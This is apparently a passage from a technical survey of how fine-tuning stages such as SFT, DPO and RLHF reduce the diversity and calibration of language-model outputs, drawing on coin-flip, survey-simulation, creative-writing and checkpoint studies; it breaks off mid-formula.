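A model that ignored the target and chose uniformly among the options would average 0.18 before sampling noise, about the same as the base models. Two of the five targets are uniform, so such a model would match them by accident. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that tuning concentrated the answers, but only weak evidence that base models can follow a stated distribution.

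Models show the same weakness when predicting coin flips with a stated bias. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told models how often a coin lands on heads and then read the token probabilities for the next flip. The base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. The tuned versions followed the stated bias somewhat better, especially near 0% and 100%. Adding a few example flips to the prompt helped, but even with 100 of them the probabilities didn't fully match the bias.

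The choice of coin can decide which model looks better. Suppose a base model always puts 70% on heads, and a tuned model always answers with the more likely side. With a fair coin, the base model's distance from the true distribution is 0.2 and the tuned model's is 0.5. With a coin that lands on heads 10% of the time, the distances are 0.6 and 0.1. Averaged over every bias from 0% to 100%, they are 0.29 and 0.25. Testing only with fair coins and dice will make base models look better at this task than they are.

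Measuring spread directly avoids this problem. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2025) tested models on sentences that imply specific odds. For a marble drawn from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was about 50%. The paper also compared the entropy of token probabilities in the base and chat versions of eight open models. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. After tuning, it fell by an average of 0.50 bits for marbles, 0.36 for short word problems and 1.19 for draws from a small range of equally likely numbers.

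The draws from a range give the fairest comparison, because the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid answers there, compared with 30% to 54% for marbles. The correct entropy averaged 2.27 bits, while the chat models averaged about 1.3 and the base models, by implication, about 2.5. Tuning therefore changed distributions that were slightly too wide into ones that were much too narrow. The chat models were also instructed to match their probabilities to the numbers, which should have helped them.

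The chat models had other faults besides narrowness. GPT-4o-mini, for example, tended to choose whichever color the prompt mentioned first if the second was white, regardless of how many marbles there were of each. A rule that always put 70% on the more numerous color would have been better calibrated on the marbles than any of the 12 chat models that Lovering and colleagues tested.

### How the distance grows during training

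The developers of OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, released the model after each training stage, so the stages can be compared. On the same five targets, Jang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added 0.03. DPO, the preference fine-tuning stage, therefore accounts for a little under half of the increase. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so we can't tell from these figures what DPO would have done without SFT.

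The effect can occur without preference fine-tuning. Mistral's developers say they tuned their 7-billion-parameter model with SFT and no RLHF, yet the tuned model's average distance was more than twice the base model's.

Further training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same kind of base model as the tuned Qwen and continued next-token training on trillions more tokens, without instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the tuned model's 0.540.

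The tuned models received their prompts in a chat template, while the base models got plain text with three worked examples, which complicates the comparison. To keep the prompt fixed, Jang and colleagues varied the weights gradually, adding a fraction α of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. Setting α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 the tuned one. They also tried α = 1.25, which moves the weights past the tuned model in the same direction.

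| Fraction of the update | OLMo-2 after SFT: distance | Qwen2.5 tuned: distance | Qwen2.5 tuned: probability of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 | 95% |

With identical prompts, Qwen's distance still more than doubled between α = 0 and α = 1, so the chat template can explain only part of the increase from 0.203 to 0.540. The last column shows that the model's probability was concentrating on one answer. All of these models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the largest models.

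### Why a model can describe what it cannot sample

GPT-4o's average distance from the five target distributions was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. None of seven changes to the prompt, such as naming the bias or showing 20 example draws, brought the distance below 0.43. When the model wrote out the probabilities instead, the distance was 0.03.

Describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it because the correct description is the same on every call. A model that always writes its most likely answer can correctly write "70% and 30%" 200 times in a row. To sample from that distribution, it has to give option A a token probability of 70% and option B 30%. Training that rewards the single best answer can remove that split without affecting the model's ability to describe the distribution.

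This version of the test is fairly easy, though, because the prompt gives the percentages and the model only has to copy them. Survey questions are harder because the model has to supply the percentages from what it has learned.

Reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to produce a random number. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw a number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an option. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant option A. GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time.

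Lists of 20 answers work much better, because the model can balance each new answer against the earlier ones. GPT-4o put the items in almost the same order in each of ten lists, which would not happen if the draws were independent. When the prompt asked for a list with only one item, the large errors returned.

The base version of Llama also wrote fairly accurate lists, with distances of 0.01 to 0.17 across the five targets, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the tuned version. So the model could already write lists that roughly matched a target distribution before tuning, and it could still do so afterward.

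### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice known as *silicon sampling*. They give the model a short description of a person, called a *persona*, and record its answer as that person's. Across many personas, the answers should be distributed like those of the real population.

Jang and colleagues compared language models' answers with people's on 100 Pew Research Center survey questions with five-point answer scales. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, which specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance between these answers and the real ones was 0.46. A single call that asked for the population's distribution, with no personas, gave a distance of 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). Three open chat models also did better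 with one description than with 100 personas.

A distance of 0.46 could mean that the simulated answers were too narrow or that they clustered in the wrong place. A follow-up experiment suggests that narrowness was part of the problem. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls made the answers more varied and lowered the distance to 0.36. It also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, which random noise would not have done. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

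### Whose answers should vary?

Simulated answers can vary too little across personas, or across repeated calls with the same persona. In a smaller test, Jang and colleagues paired each of 20 questions with five personas and ran every combination 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. The right amount of variation depends on what the persona represents.

If a persona represents everyone who fits its description, the model's repeated answers should vary as much as those people's answers do. Such groups rarely agree completely, so identical answers are almost certainly too narrow. They also make the spread across the whole population too small, because the total variance is the variance between the groups' averages plus the average variance within the groups. Suppose two groups of equal size average 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation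 within each is 1. The population's standard deviation is √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12. A model that always answers 3 for one group and 4 for the other has a standard deviation of only 0.5, even though both averages are right.

If the persona stands for one particular person, its repeated answers should vary as much as that person's would if someone asked again. Surveys seldom measure this variation, but Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used one in which about 2,000 people answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average answer, they found that 38.8% of the remaining variance did not persist from one occasion to the next. Some of the changes may reflect real changes of mind, but a simulated person who never changes an answer is too consistent by this standard.

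This also limits how much simulated people can differ from each other. If a model reproduced the persistent part of everyone's answers perfectly but added no other variation, the standard deviation of its answers would be about 78% (√0.612) of the real one.

### How widely simulated answers spread

For each question in four datasets, Ahn and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the simulated people's answers by that of the real people's answers. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people's answers varied less.

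| Dataset | Model | Questions or outcomes | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science experiments (SocSci210) | Qwen2.5-14B, tuned on human answers with DPO | 528 | 0.49 |
| Survey with repeated questions (Twin-2K-500) | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 |
| 18 studies with a shared pool of participants (Megastudy) | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 |
| US election survey (ANES) | GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 |

The 0.49 is slightly too high because it leaves out 28 outcomes for which every simulated answer was the same. But Ahn and colleagues ran that model at temperature 0, which removes random variation between calls, while its developers used 0.6. The figure for GPT-4.1 also comes from temperature 0. GPT-3's ratio is close to 1, but it is based on four questions about politics. The models, questions and personas all differ between the rows, so the table can't show that newer or more heavily tuned models are narrower.

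Some narrowing comes from the task of predicting people from short descriptions. If a description accounts for 10% of the variance in people's answers, the best guesses based on it will have a standard deviation only √0.10, or 32%, as large as the real one. These guesses vary too little to represent the population, but they are the right response when asked for a best guess. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested this by including a *random forest*, a standard statistical prediction method. The random forest's answers had 72% of the human variance, while the language models' had 67% to 85%. Preference fine-tuning can't explain the random forest's narrowness, and the language models' answers were about as varied or more so.

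Turning a distribution into a single answer also removes spread. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on a scale, using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. By default, it rounded each expected score to the nearest point. If a model gives the five points 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 10%, the expected score is 3.1, so the simulated answer is 3 and the 70% probability on the other points is lost. Averaging the probabilities over all respondents came much closer to the real distributions than the rounded answers did. But every model's probabilities predicted individual people's answers worse than the other respondents' answer frequencies did.

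A model can come closer to the spread of people's answers while predicting their mean answers less accurately. When other researchers further tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers, its ratio in Ahn and colleagues' comparison rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but the average gap between simulated and real mean answers also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Memorized survey results could make a model's answers look more realistic than they would be on new questions. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, reduced this risk by using unpublished data from 2010, in which Korean shoppers chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The results depended on the question:

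- For the number of packets, even the best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human distributions as a baseline that used the pooled human answers for every promotion. The models missed much of the variation, including the large purchases. The baseline is demanding, since it uses human data that the models didn't have.
- Asked whether they would buy any noodles at all, four models said yes every time. This was a small error, because about 95% of people said yes too.
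- For the choice of brand, several models matched people better than the pooled baseline, so simulated answers are not always badly distributed.

### Surveys that include base models

None of these survey studies compares a tuned model with its own base model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* comes close by including versions of chat models with the safety training removed. Removing it had mixed effects on accuracy and spread, and doesn't undo the rest of fine-tuning.

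*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tested both base and tuned models. It showed them short descriptions of people or situations, asked for ratings on a scale, and sampled 200 answers for each description. The tuned models' answers varied less than people's did. The base models' answers were more varied, but so many were invalid and unstable that the paper warns against reading much into them. The greater variety may be partly due to the base models failing to do the task.

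SimBench is the most direct evidence about how fine-tuning affects simulated populations. It found that tuning helps on questions where people agree and hurts on questions where they disagree. But the tuned models' results came from distributions the models stated, not from sampled answers. Tuned models describe distributions much better than they sample from them, so SimBench probably understates how narrow their sampled answers would have been.

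## Measuring the loss of variety in free text

Many people use chat models for stories, summaries and advice, which, unlike coin flips or survey answers, have no correct frequencies to match. Researchers can still measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. They have often found less variety after fine-tuning, but whether that makes the answers too narrow depends on what they should match.

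### Words, ideas and embeddings

Suppose a tester asks two models ten times each for a four-word tip on sleeping better.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Keep a regular bedtime | Avoid coffee before bed |
| Go to bed punctually | Avoid alcohol before bed |
| Sleep at fixed hours | Avoid screens before bed |
| Stick to one schedule | Avoid exercise before bed |
| Avoid changing sleep times | Avoid snacks before bed |
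| Never vary your bedtime | Avoid arguments before bed |
| Choose one bedtime permanently | Avoid work before bed |
| Follow a nightly timetable | Avoid news before bed |
| Make bedtimes more consistent | Avoid cigarettes before bed |
| Set a lights-out time | Avoid naps before bed |

The simplest measure is the share of word sequences, or *n-grams*, that are distinct. In model A's answers, 33 of the 40 words and all 30 two-word sequences are distinct. In model B's answers, only 13 of the 40 words and 21 of the 30 two-word sequences are distinct. By this measure model A is more varied, although it gives the same advice ten times and model B gives ten different tips.

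To measure variety of meaning, the tester can group the answers by the advice they give and calculate the *effective number* of different answers, which is the exponential of their semantic entropy. This number is 1 for model A and 10 for model B. A model that recommended a regular bedtime eight times and gave two other tips once each would score about 1.9.

Real models can behave like model A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) includes three short stories written for the same prompt, about a doctor and a close family member. Their wording differs, but all three open with a Dr. Amelia and an elderly or ailing relative.

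Grouping thousands of long answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and is usually near 0 for unrelated texts. Subtracting the average similarity over all pairs from 1 gives the average distance between answers.

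The *Vendi Score* turns the similarities into an effective number. It divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by the number of answers, finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, and computes exp(−Σ λ ln λ). If the answers fall into clear groups, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the nonzero λ are the groups' shares of the answers. If every pair among ten answers has a similarity of 0.8, one λ is 0.82 and the other nine are 0.02, so the ten answers count as about 2.4.

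### Summaries and stories before and after preference fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used SFT to train LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, then trained that model further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1.

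The RLHF summaries were much less varied in wording, measured by distinct sequences of one to five words, and in general meaning, measured by embedding distance. But there was no meaningful difference in how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other, so the RLHF summaries were no more logically consistent with each other.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the RLHF model tended toward a particular style. But in initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

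The RLHF training included a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues tried four strengths of this penalty and found that heavier penalties led to even less variety and generally worse summaries, although they should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. Developers therefore can't count on this penalty to protect variety.

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with 50 stories by people. Five base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and their tuned versions each wrote 50 stories per prompt, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.95. Each attempt began with the opening words of a different human story, because the base models often failed to write a story otherwise. These openings added some variety, but they were the same for every model.

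All five tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models, according to Vendi Scores for both wording and embeddings. The chat template usually reduced variety further. For two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, the researchers could also test the versions released after each training stage. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, and RLVR had little effect. On the measures that compared the models' stories with human ones, the drop was much steeper at the DPO stage than at the SFT stage.

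### Sameness within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied finished models on a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots, such as a request for a motto for a self-help page. Each of 25 models answered every prompt 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

The average similarity between a model's own answers to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of model-prompt pairs. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

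These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated prompts have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be closer than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used a baseline of pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the raw similarities suggest.

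The count of eight models also lacks a baseline. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model's answers were completely distinct from the others', and from about 22 of the 25 models if the models were indistinguishable.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured variety of ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but much of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so metaphors about other topics would probably show less repetition.

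Neither study compares base models with tuned ones. The models may agree because preference fine-tuning pushed them toward the same answers, or because they learned from much of the same text.

### When less variety means underdispersion

The usual tests of a predictive distribution don't work on free text. A PIT histogram requires outcomes on a numerical scale, and a coverage test requires a true value, but a request for a story has neither. The base model can't serve as the standard either, because its own predictions may be too spread out, as Cao and colleagues found for long passages.

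A test is possible if the tester chooses a population of human texts for the model to match. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls matching a population's distribution of answers *distributional pluralism*. The tester could then reduce each text to a number, such as the main character's age, and draw a rank histogram. If the model matched the population, a randomly chosen human story compared with nine model stories for the same prompt should have the youngest or oldest main character 20% of the time. If this happened 45% of the time, split about equally between youngest and oldest, the ages in the model's stories would probably vary less than those in the human stories. Other features would need their own tests.

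Peeperkorn and colleagues came closest to such a test, using two measures based on embeddings. *Precision* is the share of a model's stories that fall in the region occupied by human stories, and *recall* is the share of human stories that fall in the region occupied by the model's. After tuning, precision rose and recall fell. This is fairly good evidence that tuning concentrated the stories in part of the human range, because precision would have fallen too if the tuned models had merely moved to a style that people don't use. However, the base models may have had an advantage, because the human stories come from a public dataset that could have been in their training text.

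Reddit writers are a sensible standard for a model meant to imitate them, but a questionable one for an assistant whose user wants one good story, just as a forecaster asked for a best guess should not vary it at random. People, too, might choose the river most of the time, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

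Less variety in free text therefore counts as underdispersion only when the task is to represent a particular population and the model's texts vary less than that population's.

### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

One reply to these findings is that fine-tuning mostly removed bad answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, add that useful variety may have moved from differences between answers to the content of each answer. They drew five answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, using 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice.

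The average share of word stems that two answers had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the others. Part of the increase is probably due to length, since long texts share more common words and the chat answers were far longer (412 words against 37 on the disputed questions).

When a base answer contained information that was missing from the chat answer, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer unhelpful. The chat model also presented both sides of a dispute much more often, while most base answers supported one side. A single chat answer therefore shows a reader more views than a single base answer does, but counting chat answers reveals less about how common each view is, because nearly every answer presents both sides.

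Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured variety only among good answers. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, which specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and drew 32 programs per task from Llama models and their tuned versions. A program was valid if it ran without errors on test inputs, and two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed.

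When validity was taken into account, the preference-tuned models scored higher than the SFT models, which scored higher than the base models. But among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that 12 of an SFT model's 32 programs run, and ten of those do different things. After preference fine-tuning, 28 run and 16 do different things. There are now more distinct working programs, but their share of all working programs has fallen from 83% to 57%.

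The results for 100 creative writing prompts pointed the same way but are weaker evidence. There, a language model judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity, and the score for a pair was

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity).

Two stories with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 score 0.20. Two stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.5 score 0.41, even though they are more alike. High quality can therefore offset lost variety, and any judge bias toward the style of preference-tuned models would raise those models' scores.

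How much of the lost variety was error also depends on the task, as Karouzos and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

Even when fine-tuning removes many bad answers, people who draw many samples can lose good alternatives. Suppose an SFT model gives a good answer 40% of the time, and those good answers are spread evenly over 20 ideas. A preference-tuned model always gives a good answer, but its answers cover only five ideas. The table shows how many different good ideas a user can expect from each model.

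| Answers drawn | SFT model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 14 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 5.0 |

The preference-tuned model is better for someone who wants a few answers, but the SFT model is better for someone who wants 50 and can discard the bad ones. Programs that crash are easier to discard than dull stories. The loss of variety also affects groups, because if 50 students each ask the preference-tuned model once, their essays will contain at most five ideas in total.

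### Alternatives that users ask for

A user who wants a different answer can ask for one, as long as the model can still give it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether one-sided training removes that ability. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of each model toward each side, for a total of 12 training runs per model.

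They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama-3.1. The test questions were new, and some were about areas of life that the training had left out, such as work and family.

With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all test questions when the prompt favored neither side. As training continued, they also became less able to argue for or choose the other side when the prompt told them to. This happened with DPO and RLHF too. The loss appeared first in multiple-choice answers and later in free-text answers.

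In most failures, the model could not identify which option matched the requested view, so refusal alone usually did not explain them. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama-3.1 models a little more to identify the matching option for both sides. The models' ability to follow either side on request rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers mostly stayed on the side they had been trained on earlier.

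The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial fine-tuning mixes several goals, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about released models. SFT alone was enough to cause the loss. But the experiment shows that a narrow default and the loss of alternatives are different problems. Sampling a model many times with a neutral prompt reveals only the narrow default, so a tester also needs to ask for the missing answers directly.

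## Finding which part of training narrows the distribution

SFT alone was enough to make models lose alternatives in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, though people often blame RLHF for any loss of variety. To find which stage caused the loss, a tester has to measure the model after each stage and know what each stage consisted of, because the finished model's answers reflect the combined effect of all the stages. The first public argument about this went wrong because the participants didn't know how OpenAI had trained the model they were discussing.

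### The dispute over text-davinci-002

*Mode collapse* is a model's tendency to concentrate its probability on one or a few answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, described it in OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-002. The model answered "are bugs real?" nearly every time by saying that the question has no one answer, even at temperature 1. It also strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while the older base model davinci spread probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The post's original title named RLHF as the cause.

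Janus then learned that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF. OpenAI later described the model's training method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7, according to a reply to Janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Most of the model answers came from earlier tuned models. If some of these models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied narrowness that RLHF had caused.

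OpenAI did use RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. On four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The post argued that RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far entropy can fall, whereas ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

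One reply objected that the entropy of a single token can miss the problem, because a model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story in the same place. Janus's post includes an example from Paul Christiano, in which OpenAI accidentally trained a model too hard to write positive text and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

The episode is good evidence that SFT on highly rated answers can narrow a distribution sharply. We can't conclude much about RLHF from it, because both posts relied on a few prompts and on models whose training OpenAI had only partly described.

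### Comparing successive checkpoints

Some developers of open models now release a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, from each stage of training. A tester can compare these checkpoints to find which stages narrow the distribution.

1. Choose a lineage with documented training data, and note which checkpoint each stage started from.
2. Give every checkpoint the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and number of answers.
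3. Measure the spread of the answers and their accuracy.
4. Attribute each change to the stage between the two checkpoints.
5. Repeat the comparison with different data and the same method, and then with the same data and a different method.

The fourth step can mislead if the tester reports each stage's reduction in variety only as a share of the base model's variety. Suppose variety falls from 100 to 50 during SFT and from 50 to 25 during DPO. SFT removed 50% of the base model's variety and DPO removed 25%, but each stage halved the variety that remained. An early stage can also remove so much variety that a later stage has little left to remove.

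The last step is necessary because every stage combines a method with a dataset. If variety falls during DPO, the cause may be the DPO loss or the similarity among the preferred answers. To separate the two, a tester could run SFT on the preferred answers alone, starting from the checkpoint where DPO started. If SFT narrows the model as much as DPO did, the answers are the more likely cause.

### Three training routes from one base model

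Karouzos and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind, using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model. Three came from the Think route, which trains the model to reason before answering, and three from the Instruct route, which trains it to answer directly. Both routes consist of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

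The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The table gives the average embedding distance between each model's answers, as a percentage of the base model's average.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
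| After SFT | 38% | 62% | – |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and only 4% at DPO. Instruct was 38% below the base model after SFT and lost another 23% at DPO. Although both were trained with the same methods in the same order, most of the loss came at a different stage in each.

The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so the Instruct column shows variety rising from 38% to 62% during that stage. The Think examples came from two models, while the Instruct examples came from several sources and left out the reasoning. SFT narrowed the Think model's distribution and widened the Instruct model's, as we would expect of a method that trains a model to imitate examples. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more models, but the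 two datasets also differ in content and format, so the number of sources may not fully explain the difference.

DPO removed about 37% of the variety that Instruct still had. It had only a small effect on Think, but Think had much less variety left to remove, so the small effect doesn't show that DPO is harmless. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO made the Think model's answers slightly more varied.

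Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, the answers remained just as similar on nearly every task, while accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 32 percentage points. The narrowing therefore came from what the models had learned.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of diversity among all answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. Comparing the two shows how much of the loss came from removing errors. For example, if the average distance between answers fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, the drops would be 0.20 and 0.10, so half of the loss would remain when errors are excluded.

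That share was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP, a set of programming problems. Both fall between the low figure for HumanEval and the high one for IFEval. But the HumanEval figure depends on the measure. The Think models' solutions were much more alike than the base model's when the comparison used the structure of correct programs instead of text embeddings.

The narrower distributions made repeated sampling less useful. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because the Think model was already right 93% of the time.

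A fall in *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, is clearer evidence of harm. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of getting each question right. With 16 tries, it gets at least one right answer 97% of the time. After fine-tuning, it puts all its probability on one answer to each question, and that answer is right for half the questions and wrong for the other half. Its accuracy on a single try has risen from 20% to 50%, but its pass@16 has fallen from 97% to 50%.

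*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that during SFT on reasoning tasks, single-try accuracy rose while pass@k fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. Removing errors alone can't lower pass@k, so the models must have lost correct answers too.

### SFT and DPO in other lineages

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. Their diversity score, based on embedding distance, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

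Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reached a different conclusion using TruthfulQA. Liu asked each question ten times and counted how often all ten answers fell into one group. In the Zephyr lineage, which is built on a Mistral model, this happened on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO caused the collapse and SFT did not. But this measure counts only complete agreement, so it would not detect a drop from eight groups of answers to two. Liu also measured token entropy, which fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after SFT and then by a larger amount, to 0.776, after DPO.

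The next table shows how much each training stage removed, as a share of what remained after the previous stage. The measures differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Lineage | Measure | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance, 15 tasks | 62% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Embedding distance, 15 tasks | Gained 63% | 37% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | Embedding distance, poems | 54% | 48% |
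| Zephyr | Token entropy, TruthfulQA | 10% | 26% |

DPO reduced variety in every row. SFT's effect ranged from removing most of the variety to restoring some, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more for SFT than for DPO. Earlier tests are consistent with this. Jang and colleagues found that SFT and DPO affected OLMo-2's sampling about equally, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that DPO was clearly worse than SFT for a Mistral model's calibration.

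How much the distribution narrows also depends on the rest of the training recipe. In Liu's test, complete agreement occurred on 0.5% of questions for a tuned 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and on 28.5% for the tuned Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% for Qwen's base model. But Tulu 3 lost three quarters of its variety in Zhang and colleagues' test, so one task or measure is not enough to show that a training recipe avoids narrowing.

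### Can SFT create a narrow preference?

A third possibility is that the base model already had the preference and fine-tuning only exposed it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they tested. The fine-tuned model had a favorite comparison for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but its metaphors for hope were more varied. The favorites could not have come directly from the training metaphors.

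They next added a single metaphor for each topic. If it was the comparison the model already made most often, its share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. If it was the sixth most common comparison, its share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up comparisons with food at all, such as time as a sandwich, and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

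Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their results don't support the claim that it can't introduce one, because the model learned the implausible comparison for time from five to seven copies of the example. Commercial datasets can contain far more than seven examples of a pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story with a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

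The experiment shows why a tester needs to prompt the base model well. Given a bare request, a base model may continue with an advertisement or another question, which adds variety unrelated to metaphors. Fortier and colleagues report that suitable prompts alone could make base models converge on particular answers too. Some of the variety a model seems to lose at SFT may therefore have come from the base model failing to do the task.

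### What reward with a penalty should produce

For preference fine-tuning, we can calculate the distribution that perfect training would reach. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer *y*, and r(y) the reward. RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

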